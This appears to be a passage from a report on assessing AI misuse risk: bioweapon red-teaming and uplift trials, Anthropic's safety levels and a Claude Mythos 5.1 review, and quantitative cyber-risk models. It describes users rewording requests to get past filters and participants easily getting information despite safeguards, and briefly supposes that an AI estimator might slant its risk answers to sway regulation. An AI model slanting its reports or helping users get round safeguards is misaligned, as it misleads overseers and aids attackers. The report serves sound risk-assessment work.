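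Gryphon counted a risk from information only if a method could be misused and was still unpublished. AI researchers use a similar baseline when they measure uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives an attacker beyond what other tools provide. But Gryphon's rule treated everything in print as equally available. A chatbot that collects and explains facts scattered across hundreds of papers could help a novice a great deal without revealing anything new.

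### Questions along an attack pathway

Gryphon began testing AI models in February 2023. Casagrande (2023) described the work to a Senate forum that December in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*. Anthropic had first approached the company to "red-team" its models, or probe them as an attacker would. Gryphon's specialists wrote several dozen questions about critical gaps in an attacker's knowledge. The questions covered the whole attack pathway, the stages an attacker must complete in order, from choosing and acquiring a biological agent to producing and releasing it.

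These stages resemble the phases of the 2006 bioterrorism event tree. Battelle estimated how likely attackers were to get through each phase, while Gryphon examined only whether a model could supply the missing knowledge.

An LLM can answer the same question differently each time, so Gryphon asked every question at least ten times. If a model answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time, a single attempt will usually produce a wrong answer, but ten attempts have an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one correct answer. Casagrande reported that the models answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always.

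An occasional right answer helps an expert, who can discard the wrong ones, more than a novice, who cannot tell them apart. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) notes that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. Suppose a novice needs correct advice at seven stages and accepts the first answer each time. If each answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is 0.6⁷, or about 3 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, it is 48 per cent. Moderate improvements in a model can therefore make a large difference to someone who depends on it at every stage.

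Gryphon tested for such improvements using versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier. It asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times and found the earlier versions significantly worse. Casagrande told the senators that a study one year earlier would probably have concluded that the risk was low, and that models able to truly aid misuse might exist a year later.

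Anthropic had published its own account in July 2023, without naming Gryphon. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours with its model over six months. Anthropic thought the added danger was probably small at the time but might become real within two to three years. It also found that automatic filters and changes to training reduced harmful answers. Gryphon later held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to identify other kinds of misuse that Anthropic should train its models to refuse.

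Casagrande acknowledged that the questions could not show whether a model was more useful than a search engine or a library. Measuring that required comparing people who had a model with people who did not.

### RAND's experiment on attack planning

RAND ran such an experiment with Gryphon in the summer of 2023. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe 12 teams of three researchers who played attackers. Each team worked on one of four scenarios, which involved groups such as a doomsday cult and a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and another model, LLM B. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could work on it for at most 80 hours.

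Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Two of the eight came from Gryphon and two from RAND. The judges used an in-person form of the Delphi method. For each plan, those with the lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, the others added theirs, and everyone scored the plan again.

The researchers calculated each plan's viability as the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores. Both parts must work for an attack to succeed, so this measure lowers the score of a plan that is strong in only one.

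| Average score | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, the teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower on viability, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the LLMs had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64), and researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05. None of the plans was good enough for an attacker to carry out.

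With so few teams, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more. The teams' own abilities mattered more than their tools. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or LLMs scored 2.12 and 1.25 even with a model's help. Another extra team, whose members were very experienced with LLMs, had the highest score, 5.24, but the researchers attributed this to its careful reading of scientific papers. The judges also scored its plan without the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

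Casagrande had given the Senate a more worrying result seven weeks before RAND published. He said that the groups with an LLM planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, though not the scientific side. He warned that the finding was preliminary because there were few teams. In the published figures, the operational advantage is 0.88 points for LLM A (p = 0.14) and 0.31 points for the two models together (p = 0.41), and neither is statistically significant. The experiment compared two models on two scores. If those four comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.14 or lower by luck would be 1 − 0.86⁴, or about 45 per cent.

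The published result was just as easy to overstate, this time as reassurance. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that RAND concluded at publication that LLMs do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. In the report itself, Mouton and colleagues wrote more cautiously that their results could not disprove the existence of a risk. They had also tested models with safeguards in place, and LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its weak results in biology may reflect those refusals as much as limits in its knowledge.

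### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

While RAND was running its experiment, Anthropic was deciding what to do if a model became dangerous. In September 2023 it introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, and each step up requires stricter procedures, equipment and buildings. In Gryphon's 2016 models, work with pandemic influenza at level 3 was about a tenth as likely to cause an infection as work with seasonal influenza at level 2, although differences between the viruses may explain part of that gap.

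Anthropic adopted the principle that protection should increase with danger. It classified its models at the time as AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model could reach ASL-3 by substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. Anthropic would then need stronger safeguards before releasing it.

A laboratory usually knows which microbe it is handling and can look up the recommended biosafety level. An AI company has to discover what a new model can do, and may miss an ability because its testers asked the wrong questions. Laboratories also use the levels to keep microbes in, while Anthropic sells access to its models to the public. Its filters have to withstand users who, unlike microbes, deliberately try to get past them by rewording a request until something works. DHS and its reviewers had disagreed about this kind of adaptive adversary.

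In *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, Pannu (2025), a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a House subcommittee that regulators designed biosafety levels largely around the danger to individual laboratory workers and gave too little weight to society. As a result, some microbes that could cause a pandemic are in the lower tiers. Anthropic's levels avoid this mistake because they concern catastrophes. Pannu also wanted Congress to turn biosafety's "best practices" into explicit conditions of federal research funding, whereas Anthropic wrote its own levels and judges for itself when a model has reached one.

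In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues draw on a different precedent, the oversight of biological research that people could misuse. Barrett and Baum had used the same precedent for their AI review boards. Pannu and colleagues recommend testing models for dangerous capabilities, starting with those that could lead to a pandemic. They prefer this to checking models against a list of microbes, because a list soon becomes outdated and can give a false sense of security. They write mainly about models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, and say evaluators have neglected these models in favour of chatbots.

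### The planning trials that led to ASL-3

Anthropic ran planning trials similar to RAND's on its own models. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, gave novices some uplift. Even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

The results for the next generation of models were stronger. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans on the key steps. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those with only the internet.

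Anthropic presented this as an update to RAND's finding and attributed the change to better models. Removing the safeguards probably contributed too, because refusals had slowed RAND's teams. The two experiments also differed in their deadlines and grading, so they can't show how much of the change came from the models' greater knowledge.

Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards in place when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It called the decision precautionary, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help someone with a basic scientific education build a weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so. The safeguards included classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous information, as well as better protection against theft of the model.

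The release came 22 months after Anthropic predicted a real danger within two to three years. The safeguards were a precaution and do not confirm that forecast, but they show how much the burden of proof matters. RAND's readers could take a statistically insignificant difference as reassurance, whereas under Anthropic's rule such a result from a small experiment would be a reason to keep the safeguards, because the experiment could not rule out a large effect.

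### A benchmark built by terrorism researchers

Trials with people are slow, and developers release new models every few months, so companies also rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks they can give each new model. Gary Ackerman, the terrorism researcher who had become an adviser to GCRI in 2018, thought existing benchmarks took too little account of how attackers work.

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argued in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* that existing benchmark questions were not linked to the tasks an attacker would have to complete. They said the questions also focused on sophisticated threats, although less capable attackers are more likely to try and have more to gain from a chatbot's help, and left out non-biological parts of an attack, such as avoiding the police.

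The paper uses an example to show that a total score can hide which kinds of questions a model fails. Two models each answer 100 questions, divided into ten groups. One gets 40 right and the other 50, so the second looks more dangerous, but it may have answered every question in five groups and none in the other five, which could include those that measure potential damage and uplift.

Fault-tree logic shows why a model's average score can be misleading. If an attack has five necessary steps and a model independently gives adequate help with each 80 per cent of the time, the chance of adequate help with all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. A model that always helps with four steps and never with the fifth has the same average score, but an attacker who relies on it will fail unless they get help with the fifth step elsewhere.

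To build their own benchmark, Ackerman and his colleagues consulted ten specialists with experience at places such as the FBI's weapons of mass destruction directorate, the White House science office and Johns Hopkins. They divided an attack with bacteria into nine broad categories of activity, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Seven specialists and eight people with little or no technical training in biology, who imitated less capable attackers, then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might have. The team removed duplicates, questions that were easy to answer without AI, and questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

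Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) turned this structure into a test in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*. They collected more than 7,000 possible prompts by writing new ones, red-teaming and searching older benchmarks. They kept 1,010, chosen partly because the answers would indicate uplift.

In a pilot reported in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave the prompts to one freely available model, whose name they withheld for safety. Fifteen experts reviewed 942 answers, with 200 to 400 assigned to each. They rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public, and how likely an ordinary user would be to accept them. The last rating matters because believing a wrong answer can ruin an attack, and a user who distrusts a correct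 answer may ignore it.

The benchmark is a documented case of methods moving from terrorism research into AI safety. Ackerman's own career is one link, and the first paper also cites a 2024 report in which Anthony Barrett, the former analyst of chlorine attacks, recommended combining cheap public benchmarks with more thorough red-teaming. The paper treats the threat as a combination of intent and capability, and notes that a chatbot could affect both, because someone who expects good advice may become more willing to attempt an attack.

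The specialists chose tasks they expected to remain necessary for at least five years. This keeps the benchmark useful as models change, but it assumes that AI will help attackers along known routes rather than open new ones. Ackerman and colleagues accept that unexpected pathways are always possible, and that as far as they know, nobody who writes such benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack. They avoided presenting the pathway as a simple sequence because attackers may take different routes or return to an earlier stage.

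*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) criticizes the framework for concentrating on separate tasks and lacking an explicit scale for how far a misuse attempt has escalated. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends tasks that match the individual steps of a pathway, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole pathway. Estimating the probability of an attack from such scores requires a further risk model.

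Benchmarks also become less informative over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (August 2026), found that many tasks no longer showed differences between models. Recent progress was concentrated in the hard tasks that researchers consider most relevant to real danger.

### Uplift at a computer and in a laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 tested how much models from 2025 helped novices. The company Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio ran one of them, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), entirely on computers. Participants worked on problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with LLMs and with only the internet. Another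 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks under one condition or the other.

People with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as people without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. Those experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use LLMs. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards.

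The models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them, so many novices would have done better by copying the models' answers. An attacker might make the same mistakes as the novices, but could also learn to avoid them.

The other study was Active Site's laboratory trial, whose result had surprised the forecasters. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with both the internet and LLMs (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The people who assessed the samples did not know who had used an LLM. Anthropic helped sponsor the study through the Frontier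 Model Forum, an industry group.

Only about 6 per cent of the participants completed all three core tasks, with no significant difference between the groups. In the cell-growing task, however, 68.8 per cent of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The LLM group also got further on average, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

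After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

The trial was too small to settle the question, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without LLMs and 40 per cent with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Companies therefore cannot use it to prove uplift or to rule out a doubling.

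### Does hands-on skill stop attackers?

The most common objection to these warnings is that attackers lack practical skill, not information. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, such as how to recognise healthy cells by eye. A chatbot can describe a technique, but its user still has to carry it out. The objection has some historical support. Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 biological attacks among almost 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero.

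The two studies of February 2026 also seem to support it. Models of about the same generation made novices four times as accurate on computer-based tasks, but had a small and uncertain effect in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues also found that participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because people learn manual techniques better by watching them. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with LLMs came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that an LLM would have helped.

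But the details of the trial fit the objection less well. Growing cells was supposed to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people without an LLM managed it. In a 2024 Anthropic pilot with eight people, everyone did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, with or without Claude. One of the tasks that most participants failed required analyzing genetic sequences, and the models often gave wrong answers about this. That was a failure of information, which better models could correct.

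Participants in the trial also did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, which would be major difficulties for a real attacker. But they had only eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, whereas a determined group could take years and recruit someone with experience.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. RAND published their paper a year after its own experiment had found no significant uplift. The users' motivation matters a great deal here, because experiments with paid volunteers cannot show how long a committed attacker would persist.

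The objection is weakest for people who already have laboratory skills, because missing information may be their main obstacle. Casagrande told the Senate in 2023 that models could help experienced scientists with the parts of an attack that their training had not covered. Automation could also reduce the need for laboratory skills. According to Pannu, the best LLMs had outperformed most human experts on tasks such as managing robotic laboratory equipment, and their code had worked in a real laboratory.

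Lack of hands-on skill is therefore a barrier for novices, but the trials do not show that the barrier is high enough to rely on. Both trials involved models from 2025 and no participants with professional laboratory training.

### The 2026 review of Claude Mythos 5.1

By 2026 Anthropic had shifted its main focus from novices to experts. It already treated several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons. It assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 against a higher threshold, CB-2, which a model crosses if a well-resourced team could use it to replace the very specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross this threshold.

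Outside reviewers examined the published evidence and agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Anthropic had relied mostly on the judgment of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three had assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons. The conclusion therefore has some of the weaknesses of expert elicitation, and the panel was smaller than the group of 12 intelligence analysts who advised DHS in 2006.

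The reviewers also questioned an automated test in which the model had to analyse and design genetic sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it. The model had two hours with computing tools and a limited amount of text to work with, and the reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times more resources. A model that could have done better with more resources would look safer than it was. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the limit, or to show how the score changed as the limit rose.

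Anthropic had given outside organisations an almost finished version of Mythos 5.1 to test for dangers such as the model acting on its own against people's wishes, but it had not disclosed any similar outside test for chemical and biological risks. The reviewers wanted an independent assessor to see the unpublished evidence and ask follow-up questions. The National Research Council's committee had that kind of access to the 2006 bioterrorism assessment and judged it much more harshly after reading it in full.

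## Numerical risk models for advanced AI, 2024 to 2026

The threshold that Anthropic applied to Mythos 5.1 describes what a model can do, as do most thresholds that AI companies have published since May 2024, when 16 developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. A company can find that its model has crossed such a threshold without learning how likely a catastrophe is or how much its safeguards reduce the danger. Rules in the European Union and California now call for companies to assess these risks. Between April 2025 and January 2026, three groups of researchers published methods for quantifying them.

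### Rules that leave the method open

The EU's AI Act has a code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it and offer the most advanced models agree to model and estimate "systemic" risks, which include cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) quotes the code's definition of risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which such a risk might materialise. A company could meet that definition by describing the pathways in words.

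According to Jackson and colleagues, the code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and specialists disagree on what they are. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling more strictly, as combining detailed scenarios with an indication of how likely and how severe each step is. They use "threat modelling" only where an adversary intends to cause harm. The code avoids that term because it has a particular meaning in cybersecurity, and Chin adds that some AI risks have no clear attacker.

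California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to a summary by Jackson and colleagues. Developers must publish their assessments of such risks and their plans for reducing them.

In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this specifies the damage but not the probability. American aviation rules specify both. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that failures which would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. To set a limit like that for AI, a regulator would need a way to calculate the probability.

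### Probabilistic risk assessment for a whole AI system

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment started from methods used in nuclear power and aerospace. They wanted to cover as many of a system's dangers as possible, even if they could treat each one only roughly.

An engineer can assess a power grid by drawing its generators, transformers and breakers and combining their failure rates. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore begin with four groups of characteristics, which they call aspects:

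- Capabilities, such as planning.
- Domain knowledge, such as knowledge of software vulnerabilities.
- Affordances, the tools, connections and settings that allow the system to act.
- Impact domains, the parts of society or nature where harm would occur.

The assessor takes one aspect of the system at a time, imagines it at the highest plausible level, and holds the others fixed. For example, the assessor might consider what new harms a system could cause if it planned much better but had the same tools. Changing one aspect at a time would miss a danger that appears only when two improve together, so the assessor also looks for interactions. The assessor also distinguishes systems that succeed at something people don't want from systems that fail at something people do want.

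The assessor then traces each danger forward from the system to the harm, and backward from the harm to whatever in the system could have caused it. Next comes an estimate of likelihood. Murray and colleagues summarise the suggested formula as:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse given that it exists) × P(harm given misuse)

The formula as written covers only misuse. To cover loss of control, its middle term would have to be the chance that the system itself does something harmful.

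The assessor places the result in a broad band instead of giving an exact probability. For example, if the capability has a 50 to 100 per cent chance of existing, misuse a 1 to 10 per cent chance, and harm after misuse a 1 to 10 per cent chance, the result is between one in 20,000 and one in 100. A second scale runs from marginal harm to global catastrophe. A workbook combines the two into a risk level and summarises all the levels in a report card. The assessor records the evidence and assumptions behind each level.

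Bands suit estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but they can hide real improvements. If a band runs from one in 1,000 to one in 100, a safeguard that cuts a risk from eight in 1,000 to four in 1,000 leaves the report card unchanged. Wisakanto and colleagues accept less precision in exchange for breadth because they think assessors too often study a few familiar dangers in great detail.

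### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and his colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, chose to model a few attacks in detail. One of the leading researchers is Steve Barrett, who is not the Anthony Barrett of ASI-PATH. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
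3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, such as scores on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates in a computer simulation.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. The first column combines the number of attackers with the attempts that each one makes.

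| | Attacks per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 0.05 | $10 million | $10 million |
| With AI | 30 | 0.08 | $10 million | $24 million |

The uplift is $14 million a year, or a factor of 2.4. SaferAI's researchers would divide that factor into a "volume uplift" of 1.5, because there are 50% more attacks, and an "efficacy uplift" of 1.6, because each attack is more likely to succeed. This helps defenders, who might hire staff to handle more attacks and repair their software to resist better ones.

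An expert who says 30 attacks may really mean anything from 12 to 60. SaferAI therefore asks for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and for the expert's confidence that the truth lies in the range. In a simplified version, the row for attacks with AI might become:

| | Low | Most likely | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 12 | 30 | 60 | 32 |
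| Chance of success | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Damage per success | $4 million | $10 million | $28 million | $12 million |

The averages come from a standard formula that gives the most likely value four times the weight of each end:

Average = (low + 4 × most likely + high) ÷ 6

If the three quantities are independent, the expected damage is now 32 × 0.09 × $12 million, or about $35 million. This is higher than the $24 million given by the most likely values because each range extends further above its most likely value than below it. The extremes are about $1 million and $336 million.

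A computer can also draw repeatedly from the ranges to show how likely the values in between are, as Battelle did for bioterrorism. If 8 per cent of the results exceed $100 million, the analyst can report an 8 per cent chance that expected damage is above that amount. SaferAI takes all the numbers in one draw from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces consistently high results.

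### A ransomware attack in numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a leading state stealing weapons designs. The paper classified the attackers on a five-level scale from RAND and measured all harm in dollars.

The best documented model concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Groups of about ten skilled criminals break into small and medium-sized companies, copy their data, encrypt the originals and threaten to publish the copies. The estimate without AI is:

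10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The researchers had to estimate every term indirectly. They started with about 80 suitable groups. They assumed that 40 per cent of these both copied and encrypted data, which left 32, and that 29 per cent of those broke in through software flaws, which left about ten. They compared three figures for the number of attempts a year: about 150 based on what a ten-person group could probably manage, 350 based on records of successful attacks, and 400 based on the income a group needs to stay motivated. They chose 200 because they gave more weight to the group's capacity.

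The experts base the chance of success on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that real attackers use. They estimate the chance that each necessary tactic succeeds, assuming the previous one has. For example, attackers who have gained enough control of one computer are given about a 65 per cent chance of spreading to others, and those who get as far as encrypting the files are given about an 80 per cent chance of doing serious damage. Multiplying the probabilities for all the steps gives an overall chance of 6.4 per cent.

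Some tactics include several techniques, which the researchers join with AND gates, OR gates or a third kind they call CHOICE. In a CHOICE gate, any technique is enough, but the attacker has time to try only one. If two independent techniques each work half the time, the attacker succeeds 25 per cent of the time with an AND gate, where both must work; 75 per cent with an OR gate, where the attacker can try both and needs only one to work; and 50 per cent with a CHOICE gate.

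Most of the damage is the expense of recovery. Victims spend about $650,000 on recovery and an average of $165,000 on ransom, including the 70 per cent who refuse to pay. An estimate based only on criminals' income would have missed four-fifths of the harm.

### From benchmark scores to damage

The researchers used two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, each rated for difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. An expert considers an AI that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty and supposes that criminals have unrestricted use of it. The expert then estimates quantities such as the number of attackers and the chance that each step of an attack succeeds.

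This method assumes that a model that can solve a hard task can also solve easier ones. OpenAI's o3 model had solved five of the 47 BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and the numbers from 1 to 15 add up to 120, so they treated the model as if it had solved only the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

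The benchmarks also bear little relation to some parts of a crime. The researchers linked Cybench to the chance that a victim pays, partly because the benchmark includes cryptography puzzles. Skill at those puzzles may be some evidence of how well a model can encrypt files, but very little evidence of how well it can negotiate. Many experts said in their discussion that they found it hard to draw conclusions about this step from the benchmark.

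The table shows the ransomware estimates, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. The estimates with AI come from simulated experts. "Late 2025" refers to the best models of October 2025.

| | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
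| Damage per year, in millions of dollars | 102 | 103 (9 to 1,749) | 196 (30 to 2,910) |

The 102 and 103 in the bottom row are not comparable because the 102 comes from multiplying single numbers, while the 103 is the most common result in a simulation whose average is much higher. When the researchers compared averages, they found that AI increased the damage. The top of the range for late 2025 is about 200 times the bottom.

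The AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine models, with the largest proportional increase for amateur phishing. AI that solved every task increased the damage well beyond the late-2025 level. AI has improved considerably since October 2025, so the higher estimates may now be more relevant.

In some scenarios the increases came mainly from AI attracting more attackers, and in others mainly from AI making attacks more successful or more costly. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts bring more attention from the police. The researchers found some signs that AI would let attackers of electricity companies move on to bigger targets, but no clear sign of this for ransomware.

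The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the estimates also fell partly because the experts gave narrower ranges. For example, a range of 1 to 40 without AI, with a most likely value of 10, has an average of 13.5. An estimator who thinks AI makes no difference might keep the same most likely value but narrow the range to 5 to 15, which lowers the average to 10. If this happened to three factors that are multiplied together, it alone would cut the expected damage by almost 60 per cent.

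Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that critics could identify which ones they disagreed with. They also assumed that attackers could get around a model's safeguards, and left out any improvement in defences. In the earlier example, if attackers had only a 50 per cent chance of getting unrestricted access to the AI, expected damage would be $17 million, halfway between $10 million and $24 million.

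Even an accurate version of the ransomware model would not show whether an AI system met California's definition. The simulations give more than a 5 per cent chance that average damage exceeds $1 billion a year, but this is the total from many attacks that cost about $1 million each. The law, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, concerns a single event that causes $1 billion in damage. The model would have to estimate the chance of one attack that large, which is a point far along Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such extremes poorly and that officials may prefer a probability of exceeding a given loss.

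### AI systems as simulated experts

For the ransomware model, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They used a version of the Delphi method, with two rounds of estimates and a workshop led by superforecasters in between. Each expert had to give 50 estimates in each round, with reasons. The process took too much time to repeat for the other eight models.

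For those, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary specialists with different backgrounds and asked it to answer as each one. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values. Both the humans and the simulated experts estimated the smaller-company ransomware model, so the researchers could compare the two sets of estimates.

The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the humans' by 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15 per cent. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiply, so if three quantities are each 50 per cent lower, the total is one-eighth as large. In some cases the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

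The researchers take this as a sign that their other eight models may understate the risk, but that follows only if the human experts were right. Biosecurity specialists and forecasters had greatly overestimated how much LLMs would help novices in the laboratory, and these cybersecurity experts also made mistakes. One estimated a quantity at a third of its level without AI, apparently overlooking that baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though it could do everything the less capable one could.

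The five simulated specialists also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Since all five came from the same model, this agreement is weak evidence that they were right. A second round of answers did not improve the estimates.

Another problem, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that the estimator is the same kind of system as the one under assessment. A more capable model might slant its answers if it recognises that they will affect how people regulate AI. Officials may also distrust an AI's estimate even if it is as good as a human's. Participants in the 2026 workshop still wanted researchers to test the technique, because very few people understand both AI and the relevant attacks. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining the technique with human oversight.

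### A Bayesian network for deciding when to act

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the decision an official or company has to make. It uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold that would trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit. The case study, on phishing, covers AI's ability to write realistic messages, tailor them to each victim and automate the attack, as well as defenders' countermeasures.

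SaferAI also draws its scenarios as Bayesian networks, but uses them mainly to multiply the probabilities of each step in an attack. The threshold method includes defences as separate nodes and revises the whole estimate when new evidence arrives.

In an invented example of how this could work, officials agree that a developer must pause if the chance of serious phishing losses in a year exceeds 10 per cent. They estimate a 20 per cent chance that a new model gives criminals strong help and a 50 per cent chance that most companies have good email filters. Experts supply the following table.

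| Does the model give strong help? | Are the filters good? | Chance of serious losses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 10% |
| No | No | 5% |
| No | Yes | 2% |

Averaging over the filters gives a 25 per cent chance of serious losses if the model helps and 3.5 per cent if it does not. The overall chance is (0.2 × 25%) + (0.8 × 3.5%) = 7.8 per cent, which is below the threshold.

The developer then runs a test that detects strong help 90 per cent of the time when it exists, but gives a false alarm 20 per cent of the time when it does not. The test comes back positive. The new probability of strong help is:

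(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.53

The chance of serious losses rises to about 15 per cent, so the developer must pause. If every company then installed good filters, the chance would fall to about 6 per cent and the developer could continue. The filters do not change the model, so they would not affect a threshold based only on its abilities.

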